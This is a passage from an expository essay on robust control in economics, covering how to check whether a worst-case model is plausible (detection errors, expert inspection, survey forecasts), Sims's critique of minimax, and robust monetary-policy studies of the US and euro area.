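A worst case that passes a plausibility test may still be too mild. Andrew Levin and John Williams argued in 2003 that policymakers face much more uncertainty than a set of similar models can represent. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes their warning that the robustness of rules designed for such a set "may be somewhat illusory". If a central bank cannot choose between two quite different theories of inflation, a rule that allows only for small deviations from one of them gives it little protection.

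### Looking at the probabilities

Analysts can inspect the implied probabilities to find differences that detection errors don't show. Anderson and colleagues describe an economy, adapted from work by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, in which consumption grows by 0.2% a month on average and growth has a slow-moving component. They compare it with an economy that lacks this component. Suppose that the worst case lowers the average monthly shock by a tenth of a standard deviation in both economies. With 600 months of data, about the length of the postwar record they consider, the detection error is 11% in each.

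In the economy without the slow-moving component, the worst case reduces long-run growth from 2.4% a year to about 1.8%. In the economy with that component, a bad shock depresses growth for years. If we work the same shift through its equations, consumption eventually shrinks by about 0.7% a year. Many economists would accept 1.8% growth as a cautious forecast but would find a permanent decline hard to believe. Richard Dennis likewise found oddities that a detection test had missed in a monetary worst case.

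Inspection works because the people judging the worst case know things that are not in the sample. An economist knows the growth record of other countries and earlier centuries, and a hydrologist may have seen the marks of old floods in the valley. They can also reject an incoherent distribution, such as a worst-case climate that switches between wet and dry every month. Analysts could add some of this knowledge to the baseline or the data for use in the statistical test, but much of it is too loosely related to the model.

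Good left this judgement to the decision maker, which suits a private investor. A central bank or a town council needs judges who know the subject and had no part in the calculation, because its own staff chose both the baseline and ξ. It also needs to choose a standard. It could ask the judges whether they can rule the distribution out, or whether they could hold it as their own belief. The second standard is harder to meet and closer to Good's demand that the distribution be reasonable. A hydrologist might be unable to rule out a 20% annual chance of a flood and still think that nobody who had studied the river would believe the chance was that high.

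Unlike detection, inspection has no known error rate. Experts may reject a sound warning because nothing like it has happened in their careers, and no formula can settle a disagreement between them. How a model is presented can also sway them. "Growth falls by a tenth of a standard deviation" and "consumption declines for ever" may describe the same model, so an analyst should show the short-run and long-run implications together. A catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to judge, because experts may have no comparable experience to draw on.

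The judgement is more disciplined if analysts ask for it before doing the calculation. Giacomini and colleagues begin with a benchmark prior. For the labour-supply elasticity, this prior could draw on studies of individual workers. They then ask the researcher for an interval that she thinks should contain the average value of a parameter she knows about. This interval determines how far, in relative entropy, the alternative priors may lie from the benchmark. In the flood example, a hydrologist might say that the annual probability is between 7% and 15%. With the barrier in place, the worst case reaches 15% when ξ is about 0.43, so the town would not set ξ any lower.

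### Comparing the worst case with survey forecasts

Surveys offer a check from outside the model, because people who act on pessimistic distributions may also give pessimistic forecasts. *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, by Bhandari, Borovička and Ho, explains biases in household forecasts by a pessimism or optimism that is consistent with its model of the economy. The paper supports this explanation with survey evidence from different periods and households. In its business-cycle model, which has frictions in goods and labour markets, the biases have large effects on the whole economy.

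The theory of the worst case predicts the ratio between households' errors in forecasting different variables, and an analyst cannot change that ratio by adjusting ξ. Because h = −σV′/ξ, a lower ξ makes every forecast more pessimistic in the same proportion (as long as the marginal value stays the same). Suppose that a one-unit bad shock raises unemployment by 0.4 percentage points and inflation by 0.2. Households that forecast with the worst-case model should then overpredict unemployment by twice as much as inflation. If a survey found them equally wrong about both, changing ξ would not make the model fit. With several shocks the ratio is more complicated, but ξ still cancels out.

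Analysts can also estimate a worst case from market data and reserve surveys for checking it. In Szoke's *Estimating robustness* (2022), a representative consumer fears that her baseline model has the wrong persistence for consumption and inflation. Szoke estimates her worst case from interest rates and macroeconomic data, using the restrictions that robust control theory places on how the two fit together. Survey forecasts can then provide independent evidence of whether people hold such beliefs. *Robust identification of investor beliefs* (2020) makes weaker assumptions. It uses asset prices and a limit on statistical divergence to bound what investors could believe, and adds any available survey answers to tighten the bounds.

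These comparisons depend on what respondents think they are being asked. Hansen and colleagues stress that the worst case is a by-product of the decision maker's planning, not her own model. A cautious household could therefore save as if it expected a recession and still honestly give an interviewer the baseline forecast. A survey that found no pessimism would refute the theory only if we also assume that people answer with the distribution that guides their actions.

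A pessimistic survey also doesn't prove that people doubt their models. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* compares Szoke's approach with work by Monika Piazzesi and colleagues, who use professional forecasts to attribute part of the apparent price of risk to distorted beliefs. In the lecture's equations, fear of misspecification and plain error change the probabilities of shocks in the same mathematical form. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing (2020) estimate pessimism from survey data and find that it has a strong business-cycle component, so a worst case that matches the survey in a recession may be too pessimistic in a boom.

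Even a perfect match between the worst case and survey forecasts would be weak support for a policy. Economists identify pessimism in surveys by showing that people systematically predict worse outcomes than a statistical benchmark does, and they disagree about which benchmark to use. If the benchmark is sound, a worst case that matches the survey resembles a mistake many people make. That mistake helps explain how they save and invest, but a central bank would need a better reason to base interest rates on it. Surveys are therefore more useful for testing whether robust control describes behaviour than for testing whether a particular worst case is reasonable.

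### Adjusting the penalty until the worst case passes

If the penalty ξ is high enough, the worst case will pass a detection test and satisfy any judge who accepts the baseline. Balter and Pelsser describe the usual procedure as a loop. The analyst picks a penalty, solves the problem, calculates the detection error and starts again if the result is unsatisfactory. She repeats this for every new decision. If she reports only the final round, a finding that her worst case is plausible tells us little, because she would have kept changing the penalty until she got that result.

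An analyst can also adjust the test. Hansen and colleagues compared a consumer who sees the permanent and transitory parts of her income separately with one who sees only the total. They expected the second to demand more compensation for model uncertainty. At one setting with the same penalty for both, the compensation per unit of risk over four quarters was 0.39 for the second consumer and 0.24 for the first. But the second consumer's worst case was also easier to detect, with a detection error of 15% compared with 26% for the first. When they compared the two consumers at equal detection errors, the difference in compensation nearly disappeared. They then questioned the comparison, because the test does not account for the greater complexity of the second consumer's problem. They may well be right, but they raised the objection after the test had contradicted their expectation.

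One remedy is to fix the set of models before solving for the rule. Balter and Pelsser calculate the set's size from the two error rates and the time horizon, without using the decision maker's objective. Bonhomme and Weidner (2018), in *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification*, also choose a single neighbourhood for each baseline model, in which every model has at least a given detection error. This lets them compare different estimators on the same terms, which Hansen and Sargent's decision-specific worst cases would not allow. Fixing the set first prevents the analyst from tuning it to each result, but she still has to choose the horizon or the error rate, and could do so with the result in mind.

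Publishing every round of the loop is simpler. If the analyst shows how the recommended rule and its worst case change as the detection error falls from 50% to 5%, readers can apply their own standard. She can also calculate how pessimistic someone has to be before the recommendation changes. For the barrier, the break-even probability of a flood was 12.5%. A statistician with 50 years of records would confuse that with the 10% baseline about 39% of the time. The town can report the break-even probability and this error rate without choosing a value of ξ, and a hydrologist can then judge whether 12.5% is reasonable for the river.

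## If the worst case is implausible, should the rule be dropped?

Suppose a hydrologist says that the river could not flood as often as it does in the worst case used to design a town's barrier. The town could scrap the barrier, recalculate with a higher penalty, or build it anyway because nobody claimed the worst-case distribution was true. Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, argued that a decision maker should discard a worst case she finds senseless. Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors treat the worst case as a tool for finding a good rule, so it is less clear what the hydrologist's objection proves.

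### Sims's two complaints

Sims starts from Leonard Savage's theory, in which a rational person holds a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility. He accepts that maxmin may describe how people behave, but does not see that as a reason to recommend it to policymakers. Maxmin violates the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer one action to another whether or not an event happens should also prefer it before knowing the outcome. It can also lead someone to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall.

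Suppose Ellsberg's subject owns two tickets on urn B, one paying $100 if the ball drawn is black and the other paying $100 if it is red. She believes that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls are black, so each ticket is worth $40 in its worst case. A dealer offers her $41 for the first ticket and later $41 for the second. If she judges each offer by itself, she accepts both and gives up a certain $100 for $82.

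She would escape the trap by judging the two sales together, as a planner does when committing to a whole rule at the start. Barlevy (2010) adds, in the review *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, that expected-utility maximisers can fall into some Dutch books too, and that how much policymakers should worry about these traps is a matter of taste.

Sims still finds minimax useful as a quick way to generate a prior. Few people write down all their beliefs before deciding, and the sensible-looking procedures they follow instead may imply beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them spelled out. A minimax calculation gives them a complete prior to react to. That prior may be close to what they really think and still lead to a decision they had not considered. But Sims wants them to compare it, whenever possible, with beliefs they have assessed directly, and to discard it if it makes no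 sense. He thinks a shopper choosing a washing machine may reasonably settle for a shortcut, but he holds a central bank to a stricter standard.

Sims's standard is stricter than Good's. Good considers the minimax rule reasonable if the least favourable prior is reasonable. Sims treats even a reasonable least favourable prior as only a candidate, and thinks the policymaker should decide using the beliefs they hold after considering it.

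His second complaint is that most of the worst cases in monetary economics were too mild to look senseless. The studies he reviewed allowed for errors in a model's coefficients but not in its main assumptions. He named two larger gaps in economists' knowledge. They didn't know whether steadily higher inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, or how easily an economy could slide into a deflationary spiral. In such a spiral, the interest rate gets close to zero, the central bank can't cut it further, and control of the price level passes to whoever sets taxes and spending. All three studies he cited ignored the zero limit on interest rates and treated output above normal as just as harmful as output below it.

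The way economists wrote their models also hid part of the uncertainty they did study. Sims shows this with a policymaker who uses an instrument x to offset a disturbance y but does not know how strongly x works. If the effect of each unit of x has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the best choice is x = 0.8y, whereas someone sure that the effect is 1 would choose x = y. When y is at its usual level of 10, x should therefore be 8 instead of 10, and each further unit of y should raise x by 0.8 instead of 1. An economist who writes the whole model as deviations from the usual level sees only the second adjustment. If y rises by 1, she sets x 0.2 lower than she would if she were sure of the effect, but misses the reduction of 2 that was already needed at the usual level.

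Sims suspects that economists avoid putting probabilities on publicly disputed questions and assert their own side's view instead. If he is right, the uncertainties that matter most are especially likely to be missing from the worst case.

### A distribution nobody has to believe

In a 2004 paper, Hansen and Sargent describe a planner who distorts her forecasts on purpose, because doing so leads her to a rule that works tolerably well when her model is wrong. The rule limits how fast her results can deteriorate as the model's error grows. For the flood example, this limit follows from the definition of robust loss. Whatever the true probability of a flood,

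expected loss ≤ robust loss + ξ × relative entropy

where the relative entropy is that of the true distribution from the baseline. At ξ = 0.5, the town's expected loss is at most 0.124 plus half the relative entropy if it builds the barrier, and at most 0.247 plus half the relative entropy if it does not. The guarantee holds for every flood probability, and the worst case is simply the one at which the two sides are equal. The planner can want the better guarantee without believing that the river will flood as often as the worst case implies.

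Sargent made a similar point in a 2005 interview with the economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja. An observer can find a prior that would justify the planner's choice after she has made it, but she could not have named one beforehand, because the set of errors she feared was too large for her to put probabilities on. He added that people with different interests will have different worst cases. A farmer who needs water and a householder on the flood plain could share the reservoir manager's rainfall model and still plan against opposite distortions of it. This suggests that the distortions are not their beliefs about the rain.

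Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models "statistical artifacts" that let a decision maker assess how much harm misspecification could do. They interpret the penalty as an index of her fear of misspecification, and the worst case expresses that fear in units an outsider can understand. For example, the planner who builds the barrier at ξ = 0.5 is guarding against the possibility that the flood risk is 14% when the model puts it at 10%.

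Barlevy offers a bolder defence of robust rules in reply to the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who had complained that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". Barlevy argues that a policymaker who turned to robustness because she had no probabilities cannot call any model unlikely. This goes too far, since a hydrologist without a full prior can still be sure that a river does not flood every other year. Hansen and Sargent do not rely on this argument in their 2022 paper. They regard the worst case as a device but still want it to be plausible.

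### What inspection can test

A worst-case distribution is worth checking even if nobody believes it, because the check can show that the town would be paying for a guarantee against something already ruled out. The barrier is the cheaper choice only if the annual probability of a flood exceeds 12.5%. If the hydrologist is certain that the probability is no higher than 12%, the town would do better without the barrier under every probability she accepts.

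The same reasoning applies to more complicated choices. A standard result in game theory covers any finite list of models and finite list of rules. If a rule is not the best under any weighting of the models, then some other rule, or some random choice among the others, does better under every model on the list. An analyst can therefore check whether any weighting of the plausible models makes her rule the best. If none does, she could improve on it whichever plausible model is true.

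A similar problem arises with the enlarged sets that Epstein and Schneider use to keep a planner's decisions consistent over time. Hansen and Sargent point out that the resulting plan can be inadmissible under the models the planner originally thought possible. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws a decision maker views as possible from the set of priors that represents her preferences, so they can accept an implausible prior in the second set. But a public authority that chooses the inferior plan still gets worse results, even if it accepts this distinction.

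Rejecting one worst case does not show that a rule has this defect, because a different, more plausible distribution may support the same rule. The hydrologist should therefore consider the whole range of distributions under which the barrier is worth building. She can also ask whether the weights on the stated models are reasonable as beliefs. The distortion of each model is an artifact, so it is better to ask whether models of this kind have been wrong by that much before.

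### A good rule with an implausible worst case

Suppose the planner is very cautious and sets ξ at 0.2, so that the worst-case flood probability with the barrier is 23%. The hydrologist's best estimate is 10%, and she considers anything from 9% to 20% plausible, so she rejects the worst case. But the barrier is the better choice at every probability above 12.5%, which covers about two-thirds of her range. At 20% it saves the town 0.06, and at 9% it costs an extra 0.028. If the planner raises ξ to 0.25, the worst case falls just below 20%, inside the hydrologist's range, and the planner still builds, so the objection corrects the probability used to justify the barrier without changing the decision.

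Barlevy notes that in many economic models the rule that is best in the worst case is also nearly best in similar cases, because small changes in the model produce small changes in the results. He also describes a problem that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956, in which a hiker wakes up in a forest exactly one mile from a straight road but doesn't know its direction. If he walks a mile and then follows a circle around his starting point, he could have to walk as far as 7.28 miles to reach the road. The minimax path, which another mathematician derived a year later, limits the distance to about 6.40 miles.

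Barlevy says that no distribution over the road's position makes this path the shortest on average. A trivial exception is certainty that the road lies straight ahead of the hiker's first steps, but a hiker who was certain of that would not need a search plan. Many people find the minimax path sensible even though it fails this check on beliefs. Barlevy suggests looking instead at the effort of walking. If each extra mile is more exhausting than the last, the path could be the best choice for someone who thinks every direction equally likely.

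*Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* (Robert and Rousseau, 2016), a comment on Watson and Holmes, explains why the two checks are connected. In Bayesian theory, a decision depends only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and the loss, so a change in the loss can have the same effect as a change in the prior. A town that keeps the 10% probability but expects a flood to do 25% more damage is just as willing to build as one that expects the original damage and a 12.5% probability. If the hydrologist rejects 12.5%, the planner should ask an engineer about the damage before she decides against the barrier.

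### A bad rule with a plausible worst case

Suppose the planner uses ξ = 0.5 and the hydrologist finds the 14% worst case reasonable. The planner's model assumes that the barrier always works, but it fails in three floods out of ten. Because people have built houses on the land behind it, each failure causes a loss of 1.5. The average loss from a flood behind the barrier is then 0.59 instead of 0.2. At the worst-case probability, the town expects to lose 0.18 with the barrier and 0.14 without it. Building the barrier would make sense only if the annual probability of a flood exceeded 24%.

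Neither the opponent nor the hydrologist could warn her that the barrier might fail. She allowed the opponent to change how often the river floods but not whether the barrier holds, and the hydrologist had no reason to object to 14%. Sims thought this danger was the more likely one. He worried that talk of robustness would lead policymakers to pay less attention to the large, controversial uncertainties outside the set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues begin their paper with a similar warning from the statistician George Box, that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad".

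More data can make this worse. Robert and Rousseau observe that with a great deal of data, the distributions within a fixed entropy limit are all very close together, which can give a "fake impression of robustness" even if the model is badly wrong. Suppose the town estimates the river's average level from a gauge whose readings vary with a standard deviation of one metre. With 100 independent readings, an entropy limit of 0.5 lets the opponent move the average by at most 10 centimetres, and with 10,000 readings, by at most one centimetre. If the gauge reads 30 centimetres too low, the longer record makes the worst case milder without reducing that error.

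An analyst can respond by widening the set of models, but Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if she allows for too many kinds of error, she may have little useful to say about the decision. It seems better to add specific models that someone can defend, such as one in which barriers sometimes fail. To find this kind of mistake, a reviewer should ask for a list of what the opponent could not change, because the worst-case probabilities will not show it.

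### Between the average and the worst case

Some criteria give weight to the worst case without letting it alone determine the choice of rule. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2004), in *Monetary Policy Analysis with Potentially Misspecified Models*, object that a minimax policy performs well in the worst case "but possibly poorly on average". One remedy is to take a weighted average of a rule's expected loss under the baseline and its largest expected loss over a set of models, as Keith Kuester and Volker Wieland did to design a compromise rule for the euro area. Savage proposed a different remedy, minimax regret, which measures how far each rule falls short of the best choice under each model and selects the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest.

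The table applies these criteria to the original barrier, which always works. The baseline flood probability is 10%, and the hydrologist accepts any value from 7% to 15%.

| Criterion | No barrier | Barrier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss under the baseline | 0.100 | 0.120 | Do not build |
| Largest expected loss | 0.150 | 0.130 | Build |
| Weighted average, 25% on the largest loss | 0.113 | 0.123 | Do not build |
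| Weighted average, 75% on the largest loss | 0.138 | 0.128 | Build |
| Largest regret | 0.020 | 0.044 | Do not build |
| Robust loss at ξ = 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.124 | Build |

The weighted average favours the barrier once the weight on the largest loss exceeds one half. At that weight, the planner acts as if the flood probability were halfway between 10% and 15%, which is again 12.5%. She has therefore chosen a milder distribution, and the hydrologist can still ask whether it is reasonable.

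Under minimax regret, the town does not build the barrier, because building it would be a costly mistake if the true probability were 7%. The optimistic end of the range matters as much as the pessimistic end, so an analyst has to defend both. Barlevy notes that economists know little about how well minimax regret works for policies that aim at a target, such as an inflation rate. Under Hodges and Lehmann's proposal, the town would choose the option with the best average result among those whose largest loss stays below a limit. It builds the barrier if the limit is 0.14 but not if it is 0.15.

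The entropy penalty is itself a compromise. When ξ is large, the robust loss is approximately

expected loss + variance of the loss / 2ξ

with both terms calculated under the baseline. The planner gives up some average performance for less variable results, and ξ sets the rate of exchange. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a more flexible version that, like the calculation with two penalties, treats ambiguity and misspecification separately. An analyst can then soften her treatment of the stated models without becoming any less worried about errors they share.

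Del Negro and Schorfheide use past data to restrain the opponent. They start from a detailed model of the American economy and put a prior distribution on its errors, which they update with data from 1983 to 2004. They calculate the expected loss from different interest-rate rules under four assumptions about how a change of policy would affect the errors. The size of the losses depends on the assumption, but their advice is fairly stable. They recommend that the central bank not respond strongly to output growth or weakly to inflation. They also repeat the calculation with an opponent who can distort the distribution of the errors but is penalized for doing so.

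This opponent has to start from the model's recorded mistakes, so his worst case should be easier to defend. But American interest rates never reached zero in those years, so the data contain little evidence about the deflationary spiral that worried Sims. A policymaker would have to set that part of the prior by judgement.

### After a failed check

If the hydrologist rejects the worst case, Sims would have the planner discard it as a prior and assess her beliefs directly, including those about large and controversial uncertainties. She might still build the barrier if it does well under those beliefs. Hansen and Sargent would have her vary the penalties and see how the rule and its worst case change together. Robert and Rousseau find entropy limits too abstract to set by intuition, and suggest putting limits on some quantity of interest instead. For example, the town could consider only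 distributions in which the flood probability lies within the hydrologist's range.

On any of these approaches, the planner should drop the barrier if no plausible distribution supports it. If one does, she can show the town that distribution instead of the implausible one.

Sims and his opponents disagree more sharply about a worst case that passes the plausibility check. Suppose the hydrologist finds 14% plausible but, after careful thought, still considers 10% the best estimate. Hansen and Sargent's planner builds the barrier because building it is the best response to a distribution that a reasonable person could hold. Sims's planner reconsiders her estimate in light of the 14%, and if she still believes 10%, she does not build.

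## What did the worst cases behind robust monetary policy look like?

Central banks influence inflation and output mainly by changing a short-term interest rate. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting that rate. The bank raises it by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation and by 0.5 for each extra point of the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. Economists call a rule aggressive if it responds more strongly than a benchmark rule and attenuated if it responds less strongly.

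Early studies of robust monetary policy reached conflicting conclusions about which kind of rule suits a central bank that doubts its model, and Onatski and Williams (2003) list several in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*. William Brainard showed in 1967 that doubt about a model's coefficients can justify caution. Sargent found in 1999 that extreme doubt about shocks can justify very aggressive rules. Alexei Onatski and James Stock found in 2002 that doubt about how long effects take to appear called for a cautious response to inflation but an aggressive one to the output gap. The conclusions differed partly because the worst cases altered different parts of the economy.

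### An "extremely robust" rule that failed

Onatski and Williams worked with a small model of the American economy by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson. In its first equation, inflation depends on its own values over the past four quarters and rises by 0.14 points for each point of the output gap (how far output is above or below its sustainable level). In the second, the output gap depends on its own past values and falls by 0.10 points for each point of the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). The coefficients on past inflation add up to one, so inflation keeps rising as long as output stays above its sustainable level.

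Onatski and Williams first let the opponent add any errors to the two equations, up to a limit on their total size, as Hansen and Sargent do. As that limit grows without bound, the best rule raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and 1.41 for each point of the output gap. They call this rule "extremely robust".

Then they tried the extremely robust rule on a modest variation of the same model. They re-estimated the equations with a few extra lags and considered other coefficients that the data could not easily exclude. The rule made the economy unstable, with an infinite expected loss, at coefficients inside the 20% confidence region around the estimates. A version of Taylor's rule kept the economy stable throughout the 60% region.

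In the variation that made the rule fail, a one-point rise in the real interest rate lowers the output gap by 0.51 points in the next quarter, five times as much as in the original model, then raises it by 0.41 points the quarter after. These errors matter more when the bank moves its rate more. But the first calculation gave the opponent a fixed allowance of errors, however strongly the bank acted, so it did not penalize the bank for relying heavily on an instrument whose effects the bank had misjudged.

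Onatski and Williams gave this rule an unusual delay in responding to the economy to sharpen the result, and they do not use the example to argue for any one description of uncertainty. But the example shows that a rule can protect against arbitrarily large errors of one kind and still fail under small errors of another.

### Slow drift in inflation

For their main analysis, they estimated how wrong the Rudebusch–Svensson model might be. They allowed for errors in its coefficients and lags, for shocks that persist from one quarter to the next, and for mistakes in the first published figures on output and inflation, which statisticians later revise. They fitted statistical models to these errors and used them to generate thousands of possible versions of the economy.

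Onatski and Williams used the draws in two calculations. In the Bayesian one, the bank minimizes its average loss over all the draws. In the minimax one, the opponent chooses the errors, and the draws limit their size. These limits were set separately for movements of different frequencies. A low-frequency movement is a slow drift that takes many years, while business cycles last between 6 and 32 quarters. At each frequency, Onatski and Williams drew a circle around their best estimate of each error, wide enough to hold half of the draws, and let the opponent choose any point inside.

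The first worst case was useless because the opponent could make the economy unstable under every simple rule the researchers tried. They then narrowed the set, using prior beliefs under which about 90% of possible economies would be stable if the bank followed Taylor's rule. They argued that policymakers know more than the statistical model captures, and may reasonably believe that a rule close to past practice would not destabilize the economy. The calculation also assumes that the bank never abandons its rule, but a real bank would abandon one that was producing disaster.

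With the narrower set, the minimax rule was almost the same as the best rule for a bank with no doubts about its model. But the minimax rule's worst-case loss was 79.1, while the best rule's loss in the bank's own model was 27.4. Onatski and Williams then broke down the losses by frequency to see where they came from.

Under the rule for a bank with no doubts about its model, the worst case had an enormous peak of losses at frequencies near zero. Most of the harm came from slow, persistent movements in inflation. A much more aggressive rule, with responses of 3.5 and 2.5, shrank that peak but produced another at cycles of roughly 10 to 16 quarters. It protected the bank against long-run drift but made ordinary business cycles worse. The paper concluded that other economists' robust rules had probably been aggressive because they gave too much weight to doubts about the long run.

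They therefore calculated the rules again, allowing errors only at business-cycle frequencies.

| Errors allowed | Criterion | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Expected loss | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| All frequencies, weak prior | Average | 1.52 | 0.25 | 35.7 |
| All frequencies, narrower prior | Average | 2.73 | 1.18 | 29.6 |
| Business cycles only, narrower prior | Average | 2.64 | 1.08 | 26.3 |
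| All frequencies, narrower prior | Worst case | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |
| Business cycles only, narrower prior | Worst case | 1.50 | 0.50 | 27.9 |

The restriction hardly affected the Bayesian rule, which already gave little weight to slow drift. But it sharply reduced the minimax rule's responses, to exactly the values Taylor proposed in 1993.

Some of the reasons for removing the slow movements are flaws in the worst case itself. The worst-case model lay far outside the range that held the middle half of the Bayesian draws. Onatski and Williams had limited each error separately, ignoring the correlations between errors, so the opponent could push them all to damaging values together. Their circles also fitted the draws poorly at very low frequencies, and so allowed errors unlike any in the draws. A bank would have good reason to reject a worst case built this way.

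Their other reasons are weaker grounds for ignoring the danger. They point out that economists built the model to explain short-run fluctuations, and that central banks care most about business cycles. This shows that the model is a poor guide to the long run, but inflation could still drift. They also acknowledge that the persistent effect of the output gap on inflation is poorly measured and has a huge effect on losses. A bank that adopted the final rule would need some other way to guard against inflation drift, especially as Sims had named the long-run relation between inflation and output as one of the largest gaps in economists' knowledge.

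The bank was also given one type of doubt at a time. When the bank doubted only the coefficients and lags, the Bayesian rule was cautious, with responses of 1.44 and 0.55, and the average loss was slightly lower than with no doubts. Most of the likely errors made the economy easier to control. Yet no minimax rule existed, because the opponent could find an unstable economy for every rule. Doubts about the persistence of shocks raised the worst-case loss by about 65% but barely changed the recommended rule.

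### Shocks that last too long

In *Robust Control with Commitment* (2006), Richard Dennis, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied economies in which households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect the central bank to do. The bank can therefore influence them today by making promises about future interest rates, and it commits itself to keeping those promises.

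Dennis's smaller model has two kinds of shock. One changes how much households want to spend, and the other, a markup shock, makes firms raise prices relative to their costs. In the baseline, 80% of a shock remains after one period. He chose the penalty that gives a detection error of 10% with 200 observations.

The main change in the worst case is that shocks last longer. If we leave out some smaller terms in the worst-case equations, the share of a markup shock that remains after one period rises from 80% to about 89%. The shock then takes almost six periods to fade by half, compared with about three in the baseline. For spending shocks, the share rises only to 84%. Markup shocks are more harmful because they push up inflation, and the bank has to depress consumption to bring it down.

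Outsiders can judge this worst case. An economist could check whether the effects of past increases in firms' markups have ever lasted twice as long as the model predicts. Dennis's second model, in which wages as well as prices adjust slowly, has a stranger worst case. The bank mainly fears technology shocks. In the baseline, 95% of such a shock remains after one period. In the worst case the corresponding coefficient is greater than one, so the shock would grow by itself if feedback from wages and from the bank's earlier promises did not restrain it. The detection error is again 10%, but someone who accepted the first worst case might well reject this one.

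In the smaller model, fear of persistent shocks made the central bank less aggressive. If its baseline model was correct, it changed interest rates less after a markup shock than a bank that trusted its model. Dennis presents this as evidence against the popular belief that robust policy is aggressive.

To reach that result, he had to correct a mistake in how Hansen and Sargent calculated what happens when a bank follows a robust rule but its fears are groundless. This calculation involves removing the opponent from the solution while leaving everyone's decisions unchanged. A bank that keeps promises also carries forward a record of them, represented by a set of shadow prices. Because the bank does not know that its fears are groundless, this record should develop in the same way with or without the opponent. Hansen and Sargent's 2003 procedure could change the record when it removed the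 opponent.

Plots of the economy's response to a shock showed the consequences clearly. In the smaller model, the procedure produced higher inflation and larger interest-rate increases, which made a cautious bank look aggressive. In the larger model, it could make interest rates and output oscillate in swings that grew without limit, even though the economy was stable both for a bank without doubts and in the worst case itself.

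The explosive oscillations appeared at a penalty so high that the detection error exceeded 49%, which would normally suggest that the bank was guarding against very little. An analyst who reported only the detection error would have missed the instability, because the detection test depends on how the shocks behave and the instability came from the bank's promises.

By Dennis's account, he sent Hansen and Sargent the first version of his paper in April 2005. They acknowledged the error, changed the distortions the bank fears and revised the relevant chapters of their book *Robustness*. In the new formulation, the bank also fears that households and firms will use the distorted model to form their expectations.

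He then solved both models again in this way. In the smaller one, the worst case for markup shocks was almost the same as before, with about 89% of a shock remaining after one period. But the robust bank now behaved like a bank that trusted its model, whatever the penalty, because it could completely insulate the economy from the errors it feared by influencing expectations. In the larger model, its fears mainly changed its promises about future policy. Nearly identical worst cases can therefore accompany a more cautious policy or no change in policy, so an analyst has to show the policy rule alongside the worst case.

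### Robustness against a known mistake

An economist can also build an artificial economy in which the central bank makes a particular mistake, and test whether robustness protects it. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) did this in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, using Sargent's explanation of American inflation in the 1970s.

In Sargent's simplest model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and the central bank's loss is half the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation. If people expected no inflation, the bank would gain by creating some. People understand this and raise their expectations until the bank no longer gains from surprising them, which happens at 5% inflation. Unemployment is still 5%, so the bank's loss is twice what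 it would be if it could commit to zero inflation. Economists call the outcome with 5% inflation the Nash equilibrium and the one with zero inflation the Ramsey equilibrium.

Sargent's bank doesn't understand this process. It repeatedly estimates the relation between inflation and unemployment, giving more weight to recent data, and treats the latest estimate as the truth. When the estimate suggests that inflation reduces unemployment, the bank raises inflation towards 5%. Eventually a run of chance shocks makes the relation seem to disappear, and the bank brings inflation down to nearly zero. Then the apparent trade-off returns and the cycle repeats.

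Tetlow and von zur Muehlen considered three ways the bank could allow for its uncertainty. A Bayesian bank adjusts its policy for the standard errors of its estimates. A bank with "structured" doubts thinks particular coefficients could lie anywhere between stated limits and prepares for the worst values. A bank with "unstructured" doubts imagines an opponent who adds an unexplained error to its equation for unemployment, much as Hansen and Sargent do.

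The Bayesian bank did about as well as one that ignored its uncertainty. When the researchers made it act as if its estimates were far less reliable, it went through fewer cycles but spent longer at 5% inflation, which left people worse off. The bank with unstructured doubts made the cycles worse. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen write that robust control in this form was "too potent for the disease of misspecification". A bank with structured doubts did better in some versions than one that ignored its uncertainty, and it could avoid the high-inflation equilibrium when its doubts concerned the right part of the model.

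These results come from one very simple economy, and the researchers knew which part of the bank's model was wrong, whereas a real bank would have to guess. The results still support the advice Onatski and Williams drew from their failed rule, that the bank should specify what kind of mistake it fears before asking how bad that mistake could be.

### The beliefs behind a minimax rule for the euro area

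When the euro was introduced in 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) had no history of common monetary policy from which to estimate a model. Its economists combined data from the member countries and built several models that differed in how they described the new economy. In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2005) took four of these models, all used for policy analysis at the bank, and looked for a rule that would do tolerably well in each.

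The Area-Wide Model assumes that people mostly form expectations by looking at the past, so inflation is slow to change. The Smets–Wouters model assumes that households and firms plan ahead, and its inflation settles quickly. The other two models, by Günter Coenen and Wieland, lie in between and differ in how workers and firms agree on wages. One uses Taylor's theory of wage contracts, and the other uses a theory by Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore that gives past inflation more influence.

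The rules they compared set the interest rate according to its previous level, inflation and the output gap. They measured losses by the variability of inflation, output and changes in the interest rate, and varied the weight given to output. No rule designed for a single model was safe in all the others. For a central bank that cared only about stable inflation and interest rates, the best rule for the Smets–Wouters model made the economy unstable in the Area-Wide model.

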